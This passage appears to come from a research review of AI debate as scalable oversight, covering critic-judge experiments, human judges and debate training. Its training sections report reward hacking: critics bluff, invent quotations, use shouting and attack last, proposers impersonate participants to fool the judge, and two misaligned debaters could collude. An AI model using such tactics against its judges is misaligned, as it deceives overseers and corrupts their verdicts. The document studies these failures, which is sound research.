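In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its own first answer. Jiang and colleagues call these positions fixed, but the models had chosen them. The experiment therefore tests whether allowing concessions helps, not whether models criticise better when someone assigns them a side.

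The table gives average accuracy over three sets of questions and two judges.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better of the two models, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

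Choosing between the two models' answers at random would score 50%, so debate added nothing to the judge's ability to tell them apart. Judges did better when the same models made their cases separately. For GPT-4o and Claude, separate arguments also scored higher than disagreement resolution. Always trusting the better model scored highest, but a developer would need to know in advance which model was better.

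Whether disagreement resolution beat debate depended on the judge. In another comparison, using GPT-4o and Claude with three judges, disagreement resolution scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a dispute, while weak ones find it easier to verify an agreed answer.

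The weak judges showed little sign of verifying anything. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in a check of 607 agreements, the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times. More than a third of all exchanges ended in agreement on the wrong answer. The judge's score therefore mostly measures how often the two models agreed on the right answer, much as in multi-agent debate.

GPT-4o conceded especially easily, switching answers in 86% of its turns (from wrong to right in 50% and from right to wrong in 36%), so the outcome depended largely on Claude. Accuracy dropped sharply on the hardest set of questions.

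The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong answers. Jiang and colleagues converted "high" confidence to 75% and measured the squared difference from the outcome, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. They report that the models were well calibrated when they held or adopted right answers and badly calibrated otherwise, but a model that always reported high confidence would show the same pattern, with an error of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6's errors were about 0.07 and 0.54, so it must have reported high confidence almost every time, whether it was right or not.

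The method also assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the answer. Jiang and colleagues consider it about as vulnerable to a dishonest model as debate is. It may be more vulnerable, because if a dishonest model persuades its opponent to concede, the judge has no objection to examine.

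## When does a critic help a weaker judge?

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which the critic could endorse the proposer's answer but could not change its position after agreeing or disagreeing. Elasky and Nakasako had already given up on debates between two proposers. *When does debate help a weak judge* explains that they did so because a debater whose score depends only on its own answer has no incentive to engage with the other debater's answer.

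The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, which hidden tests can mark, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, one model served as both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged whether the proposer's answer was right. The judge saw one of the following:

- **Answer only.** The problem and the proposer's answer.
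- **Consultancy.** The same, plus two speeches in which the proposer defended its answer.
- **Single critique.** The answer, plus the critic's verdict and its reasons.
- **Full debate.** The single critique, followed by two rounds of speeches from both sides.

The table shows macro-F1, the average of a judge's score on right answers and its score on wrong answers. The last column shows the score for the critic's own verdicts, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong verdicts.

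| Task, debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate | Critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
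| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The experiment could probably have detected a gain of three to five points in those two, so a smaller gain is still possible.

The first Qwen result depends partly on the prompt. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and build its own test of the program. A simpler prompt raised the consultancy score to 0.77 and barely changed the debate score, which cut debate's gain over consultancy from 14 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable.

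### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must classify answers as right or wrong better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The table supports the claim that the critic must be better than the judge. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge did when it saw only the answer, and the judge's score rose to roughly the critic's level. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge or worse.

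A more obvious test, whether a model checks answers better than it produces them, does not separate the successful pairings from the failed ones. All the debaters passed it, including those in the two failed pairings. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems but classified 76% to 91% of the answers correctly.

With only five pairings, other differences between the models could explain the pattern. A rerun that changed only the judge gives better evidence that a critic adds little when the judge could have reached the same verdict alone. The researchers kept the debates by Qwen3.5-122B but had that model judge them instead of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. The answer-only score rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while the debate score stayed at about 0.84. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the lead was 1.9 points, small enough to be chance.

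### Whether the judge checks

The researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' written verdicts to find out what the judges did with a critique. Claude Opus counted a judge as verifying if the judge did its own work, such as tracing the program on an input or deriving a puzzle's rule. The table covers only correct verdicts.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
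| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less after a critic had spoken, with a drop from 82% to 31%. No person has tested the reviewer's labels, but a few doubtful cases could not explain a drop that large.

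These results can't show how much checking matters by itself, because the two judges that checked less also had critics with little or nothing to add. Even if the gpt-oss judge had checked thoroughly, its critic would still have been worse than the judge itself. Its scores also didn't fall measurably when it stopped checking. Separating the effect of checking from that of critic strength would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, or a weak critic with a judge that does.

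### Fewer wrong answers accepted

When a developer uses the verdicts as rewards, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the proposer for bad work. Debate reduced this error in all three successful pairings. The published figures imply that the Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after consultancy and 33% after debate. The rate fell from about 49% to 22% for Gemini, and from 70% to 47% for Opus. None of the three judges rejected more right answers after debate.

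When the baseline is instead the answer alone, debate helped Opus mainly by making it reject fewer right answers. It rejected about 35% of right answers without any speeches and about 1% after debate, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 47%.

Critics made the same kinds of mistake. They endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones, especially on the logic puzzles. False objections made up less than 2% of their verdicts there and 3% to 11% on code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false claim about a grid is easy to test against several examples, whereas a faulty trace through a program looks convincing to a judge that can't run the code. In one case, a critic left out a step when tracing a correct program. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the trace.

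### A judge that checked

One programming task asked for a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or the answer "No" if no such tree exists. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from attaching every other point directly to the root, so that the root's subtree has size n and each of the others has size 1. With three points, the total must be at least 5. The proposer's program answered "No" only for totals below n, so it accepted three points with a total of 3.

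When the Qwen judge saw only the program, it traced the three examples supplied with the task and one easy case, found no problem and accepted the answer.

The critic officially agreed with the program. While drafting its first speech, it worked out the 2n − 1 limit and realised that the program might fail, but it had been instructed not to change position, so it wrote a confident defence. The draft seems to have leaked into the debate, since the proposer tried to explain the problem away in its next speech. The judge then tried three points with a total of 3 and followed the code line by line. The code printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected both the program and the critic's endorsement.

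Elasky and colleagues summarise this as a critic supplying an objection for the judge to verify. The transcript supports their account of the judge, but the critic's verdict was wrong, and the useful doubt came from reasoning the critic had decided to leave out. Their logic puzzle example is similar. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into a second corner, but then dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge returned to the copied corner and rejected the answer because of it.

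In both cases, the critic's verdict alone would have been bad advice. Seeing the critic's reasoning let the judge recover an objection the critic had abandoned. The cases also suggest that critics should be allowed to change their minds, since the first critic found the fault after committing to a position.

### A judge that didn't

In another task, gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that started with 1, doubled it until it was at least n, and printed four times the result. For n = 0, the program prints 4, but the correct answer is 1. The critic said the program was incorrect and identified this case, but mistakenly claimed that the program would print 0.

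The gpt-oss-20B judge responded with a table of test cases. According to the table, the program had a special rule for n = 0 and correctly printed 1. The code contains no such rule, but the judge declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues use this case to illustrate judges that treat a critique as testimony to summarise. The judge's reply looked like a check, but it never traced the code on the disputed input. Anyone auditing a judge therefore has to compare its steps with the program, not just look for a worked example.

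Judges that usually check can invent results too. In one debate, both models correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen judge rejected it, claiming that it overwrote the last item of a list, even though a condition just before the relevant line prevents this. The instruction to build an independent test may have encouraged the judge to find a fault, so the researchers tried the simpler prompt. But that prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of that judge's verdicts were in an unreadable format.

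### One critique is enough for a verdict

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The later speeches changed more of Qwen3-4B's verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but didn't improve its macro-F1.

Dropping the rebuttals also saves money. A full debate between the larger Qwen models cost about 5.9 cents per problem, compared with 2.1 cents for a single critique. For Opus, the costs were $1.55 and $0.76.

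More text without a critic did not produce the same benefit. The researchers gave the Qwen judges two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. The larger judge did not clearly do better than it had with one consultant, and the smaller one scored 5.6 points lower.

One likely reason is that the critic had already explained its verdict and neither side could concede, so the rebuttals mostly restated positions. Rebuttals might help more in debates where the speakers can change their minds or where the first critique is short. They could also matter during training, which this experiment didn't cover.

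### Mathematics, and a critic who is wrong

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge* added three pairings, each tested on 721 to 745 mathematics problems. The scores are again macro-F1.

| Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

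The update counts the first two pairings as successes, bringing the total to five out of eight. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well with the answer alone. Consultancy had made it agree too readily, and debate only corrected that. Qwen3-4B did worse with the full debate than with no discussion. Of the three judges, only Qwen3.5-35B did better with a critic than with the answer alone.

The marking scheme for mathematics is also weaker than the one for code. In an earlier pilot by Elasky and colleagues, a proposer assumed without proof that the best sequence in a problem was a straight line, and the critic accepted the assumption. The final number was right, so the experiment would count the critic's acceptance as a success, even though the critic had not checked the step that mattered.

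The update also compared the judge's recall when the critic was right with its recall when the critic was wrong. Recall fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss, and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smaller Qwen pairing. *When does debate help a weak judge* concludes that much of the gain probably comes from the critic's better classification and that "the judge's behavior is likely just rubber stamping".

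A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so these judges did not always copy it. Some of the drop must also come from question difficulty, because problems the critic gets wrong tend to be hard for everyone. Measuring how much the critic misled the judge would require the judge's answer-only score on those same problems.

A judge that verifies in 98% of its correct verdicts seems unlikely to be accepting critiques without checking them. But it could still anchor on a critique, instead of on an answer, if it traces a program only on the inputs the critic chose or stops once its work agrees with the critic's conclusion.

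If the judge mostly adopts the critic's verdict, a developer could get almost the same scores by using that verdict directly. In the code and logic experiments, the successful judges scored within about three points of their critics. A judge is still needed because the critic may be dishonest or may learn to exploit its position, but a judge that copies the critic offers no protection against this. These critics weren't trained to win debates, so the experiments don't test whether a judge can provide that protection.

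Each judge also came from the same company as its debaters. One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* suggested that related models might understand each other's arguments better but share blind spots. The authors expected the blind spots to matter more and planned to test judges from other families.

### Is macro-F1 unfair to consultancy?

Another objection, from a commenter the authors address as Julian, is that consultancy makes judges more likely to accept answers, and macro-F1 can favour judges whose verdicts are more evenly divided, even if they are guessing.

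The authors replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. A judge that accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in acceptance explains about one of the 14 points.

Debate also did significantly better than consultancy on Youden's J, which gives no credit for guessing, in all five successful pairings. The published figures imply that J rose by 0.26 to 0.29 on code and logic and by about 0.12 on mathematics. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on code and logic and by 2.5 and 5.0 points on mathematics. This answers the objection to the earlier measure, but all these comparisons still use consultancy as the baseline.

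Julian also objected that because the critic is free to agree, the format is "a scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate. The authors accepted that it isn't adversarial. The results are good evidence that a second model's review can improve a verdict, but they provide little evidence about whether competition between debaters exposes lies.

### Human judges

Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate opposite sides of questions about little-known technologies. They collected 507 judgements from people in five experiments, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from the 92 people who read a debate and judged alone.

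The 92 people started with 41.3% right, below the 50% that guessing would give, so more than half of their rise to 57.6% only brought them up to chance. A group that size would score at least 57.6% by guessing about one time in eleven. The changes of mind are more convincing evidence of improvement. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it.

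Among the 80 people who heard a consultant instead, 16 of the 39 who started with a wrong answer corrected it, and 18 of the 41 who started with a right one abandoned it. They apparently found the consultant persuasive whichever statement it defended. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, although their accuracy didn't improve. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58% to 68%.

People who were more confident after reading a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the case in groups, 61% of the judgements made after reading the debate were right, compared with 74% among people who were at least 75% confident. A developer could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further review.

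After a debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different claim on the same technology. Accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate. The researchers read this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but 58.4% isn't significantly above chance.

### Model judges

When models judged the same debates, the results were much less consistent. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 may have declined. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no clear change. Three small open models lost accuracy, though only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72% to 48%, was statistically significant.

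Much of the small models' difficulty came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, and 27% when it came second. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83% and 42%. A judge that mainly follows whichever argument comes first gains little from a better argument. Order had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the larger models already scored between 85% and 93% before the debate. To test whether debate could correct a mistaken judge, Carro and colleagues told models to hold either a true or a false belief about the technology. Debate then raised the overall accuracy of GPT-4o from 54% to 61% and of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change.

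Those averages combine opposite changes. GPT-5.2 judges with a true belief improved from 86% to 99%, but those with a false belief fell from 17% to 6%. Debate had given the judges more material to support the belief in their instructions.

### Panels and voting

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the best result for people.

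Most of these gains came from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals answered correctly about 59% of the time after reading it. Voting therefore added roughly four percentage points, and weighted voting added roughly seven.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When people talked in small groups after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who discussed the case with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

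Pressure to agree made panels of identical models less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The loss came from panels in which most members held the true belief, where accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference in any format.

A mixed panel of seven judges, drawn from different models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while a panel of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In identical panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 26% of cases, and a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 18%. In mixed panels, those rates were 19% and 26%. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the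 personas made the difference.

### Why people and models might differ

The human judges knew little about the technologies, so the debates gave them new information. The stronger model judges probably knew most of the facts from training and had little room to improve. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it fills a gap in knowledge than when it has to overturn a belief.

The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, while the small open models may be too weak to assess its arguments. Human judges might fall in a useful range between them. This agrees with the 2024 results from Kenton and colleagues, in which the weakest and strongest judges gained least when nothing was hidden from them. However, neither study varied the gap while holding everything else fixed.

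The false beliefs also make it hard to compare people with models. People held their own beliefs, whereas the models got theirs from a prompt, which also instructed them to ignore their general knowledge but change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stayed wrong might have been following the instruction to ignore its knowledge, rather than failing to understand the argument. A fairer comparison would use recent facts that neither group could already know.

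Carro and colleagues argue that their null results extend those of Elasky and colleagues to factual claims and assigned sides, but the two sets of experiments are only partly alike. In the code and logic experiments, the judge could check an objection against the program or grid, and the critic's agreement was also a clue. In the debates about technology, one side always objected, and the judge had no source for checking a disputed fact.

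The requirement that the critic classify answers better than the judge doesn't apply directly when both debaters are copies of one model with assigned sides. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't transfer cleanly to that format. They also didn't use human judges, so nobody knows whether people would check a critique of a program or simply accept it.

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers audit their particular critic and judge before deployment. The developer takes a sample of answers known to be right or wrong, compares the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone, and examines whether the judge tests the critic's claims. The sample has to resemble the intended work. Such a sample is feasible to collect for programs with good tests, but much harder for research plans or long reports, where the developer may need a critic because nobody can say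 which answers are right.

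## What happens when models are trained to debate?

The critics described so far attacked every answer with the same skills they started with, but training changes a critic. If it is rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, it will learn whatever makes the judge reject answers, which may be finding errors or bluffing. The proposer learns at the same time, and the judge's verdicts determine what it learns. This matters to a developer because only the proposer's first answer is used after training.

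### The training loop

One round of training, in the version that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026, goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads all three texts and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times, because its verdict can vary from one attempt to the next.
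4. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. The training algorithm makes each player more likely to produce the kind of text that earned it a high reward.

Training never changes the judge. A single model plays the other two roles with different prompts, so it learns both to write solutions and to attack them. The rewards do not use the true answers.

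If the critic of the faulty booking function suggests a booking from 9 to 12, and the judge traces that case, most votes will go against the function. Training then makes the proposer less likely to write programs with this bug. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject a correct function, training penalizes the proposer for good work.

### Trained debaters in 2024

Early researchers trained debaters to argue for assigned answers and measured the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan tried this in 2023 and found no significant improvement. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported that accuracy improved when a small model, Llama3-8B, was trained to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

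For each debater's turn, the researchers generated two speeches for the same side and continued the debate to its end from each. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts, because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The table shows the judge's accuracy, averaged over models from different stages of training.

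| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Only the last two points could have come from debaters replying to each other, and judges did just as well with one-speech debates, which contain no replies. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from judges seeing a case for both answers.

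Having an opponent seemed to change what the models learned. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech was repeated from their first. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge were closely correlated with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge (0.98). For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the trained judge.

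Since the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment couldn't test whether debate training makes a model's own answers better.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the training.

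The researchers compared debate with two other ways of setting the reward. In one, the judge voted on the solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the true one, which served as an approximate ceiling. They measured accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% |
| Judge with debate | 74.74% |
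| True answers | 77.30% |

Accuracy was 4.67 points higher with true answers than with the judge alone, and 2.11 points higher with debate than with the judge alone. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap (2.11 / 4.67).

That percentage is imprecise. It comes from three training runs with the judge alone, four with debate and only one with true answers. Moving one of the three accuracies to the lower end of its published range can change the percentage to as little as 23% or as much as 66%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% chance that debate's best accuracy is really higher than the judge's alone, but acknowledge that this overstates the certainty because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

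The researchers consider it more important that the accuracy gains from debate lasted. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the rewards kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its best. A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

### How the judge's reliability held up

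To follow the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. If TP is the number of right solutions that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose a proposer writes 75 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, both before and after it learns to fool the judge.

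| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After | 74 of 75 | 23 of 25 | 76% | 0.17 |

The judge's accuracy still looks respectable in the second row because most solutions are right, but it has almost stopped rejecting wrong ones.

In the experiment, MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. Without a critic, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating another participant by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the judge continued to work through the mathematics. The proposer didn't develop the habit of impersonating others, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

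Kenton and colleagues can't fully explain why debate protected the judge. Two simpler changes did not protect it. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than before. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its best accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

One of their side experiments suggests why reward hacking spreads so easily. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, gains in the judge's approval carried over well to new problems, but gains in mathematical skill did not. A method of fooling the judge can work on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps only with some. So even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour across many problems.

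Debate training is also slower and more complicated. Only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The researchers also had to quarter the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the model, to keep training with two players stable.

### What critics learn to say

Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. Kenton and colleagues also tried telling it to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was correct, and after training the critic behaved the same way with either prompt.

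The critic is never rewarded for confirming a right solution, so training removes this behavior regardless of the prompt. Suppose the judge gives a right solution all eight votes if the critic confirms it, and seven if the critic quibbles about the wording of the problem. The honest critic then gets a reward of 0, and the quibbling critic gets 0.125.

The trained critics pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. They also nitpicked, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The nitpicking won an occasional vote but rarely a majority. In their companion post, Kenton and colleagues add that critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

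The researchers don't object to the critic being one-sided. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They would accept a critic that lied, as long as the proposer's answers became more accurate. But they count the theatrical language as an attempt to exploit the judge.

This problem ruined preliminary training runs, which had no limit on the length of critiques. Critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. The main experiment therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward when a critique went over. The critic's private reasoning was not limited. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, although critics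 allowed 150 words were more aggressive.

A word limit works well if the objection is as short as "try 9 to 12". But it could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw in a long proof, and the judge may then miss it.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the true answers to reward the critic in one of two ways. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, so the ability to find errors was not the main obstacle. Critics rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

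The rules of the debate may have added to the difficulty. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, so even after an objection exposed a bad step, the judge still had to work out whether the answer was right. Under that rule, debate saves the judge much less work than it is supposed to.

### Players told to mislead

The researchers also prompted the proposer to give wrong answers, to see whether training would override a harmful instruction. The proposer's accuracy started much lower but recovered to about its usual peak, with or without a critic, apparently because misleading the judge was harder than solving the problem. When they used a weakened judge and also told the critic to lead it to the wrong verdict, the proposer's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable.

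Kenton and colleagues recognise that this is a mild test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and a model that had already learned to deceive might behave differently. In a companion post, they note that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both players try to win. Two misaligned players could cooperate to fool the judge, so the method depends on starting with a model that doesn't do this.

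### Why a rebuttal helped a weakened judge

In another version of the experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem by itself. They compared using no critic, a critic, and a critic followed by a rebuttal from the proposer. The judge stayed most reliable with the rebuttal and least reliable with no critic, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

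The critic mostly bluffed with this judge, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A judge with no room to check such claims tended to believe them. The rebuttal let the proposer, the stronger model, answer them. The judge then focused more on the mathematics, even though the rebuttals were also full of accusations and capital letters.

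Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal did not help, presumably because that judge already caught most of the bluffs.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts when the debaters were untrained, but cautioned in *When does debate help a weak judge* that rebuttals might still be valuable in training. The weakened judge gives a reason to expect this, since an untrained critic has no practice in bluffing and so leaves less for a rebuttal to correct.

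### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a similar loop with the model Qwen3-30B and an easier set of mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose in that experiment too, and with a weak judge it rose further than in training without a critic. But the judge became less reliable, because the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree first and attack in its final message, when the proposer could no longer reply. Each format had only one training run.

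A proposer can improve even while the judge gets worse. Many training algorithms, including the one in this experiment, compare several solutions to the same problem, so the proposer learns from the difference in their votes. Suppose the judge at first gives right solutions seven of eight votes and wrong ones four. If harsh language takes three votes from every solution, right solutions get four and wrong ones get one. The judge now rejects right solutions half the time, but they still get three more votes than wrong ones. If the critic wins every vote, the difference disappears and the proposer learns nothing, which would fit the collapse in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

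Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the task. Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems and judge solutions to them, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. If most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to report and can increase its reward only by misleading the judge.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critics also took over on hard problems when they had no word limit. Three other differences could matter:

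- **Length.** Messages in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could run to several hundred words, compared with 150 at most in the main DeepMind runs. The failed runs without a limit support this explanation.
- **The judge's ability.** Wells and colleagues saw the judge deteriorate more slowly when they used a stronger one, and Kenton and colleagues saw theirs do worse when they weakened it.
- **The last word.** The critic spoke last in both formats that Wells and colleagues tried. It also spoke last in DeepMind's main format, where the judge held up, so this advantage isn't enough to cause the failure by itself.

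Length and the judge's ability have the best support, because researchers varied each within a single experiment. Nobody has yet rerun either set-up with the other's limits.

### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question more cheaply by generating many answers and selecting the ones the judge scored highest, instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the debates by answering "yes" or "no", and the group used the probability of "yes" as the score.

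Picking the best of n draws imitates the pressure of training. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, its chance of selection is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being picked in one random draw and an 18% chance of being picked at least once in ten. The researchers could vary this selection pressure separately for each player.

Without a critic, more pressure on the proposer in programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging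 the judge's scores over many critiques helped a lot, while favouring the harshest ones mostly did not.

The main experiment had only 28 questions, so it could have missed small effects. Results also varied by question. Stronger selection of critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the selected critiques more often contained a working counterexample. It made results worse on a problem where no critique contained one.

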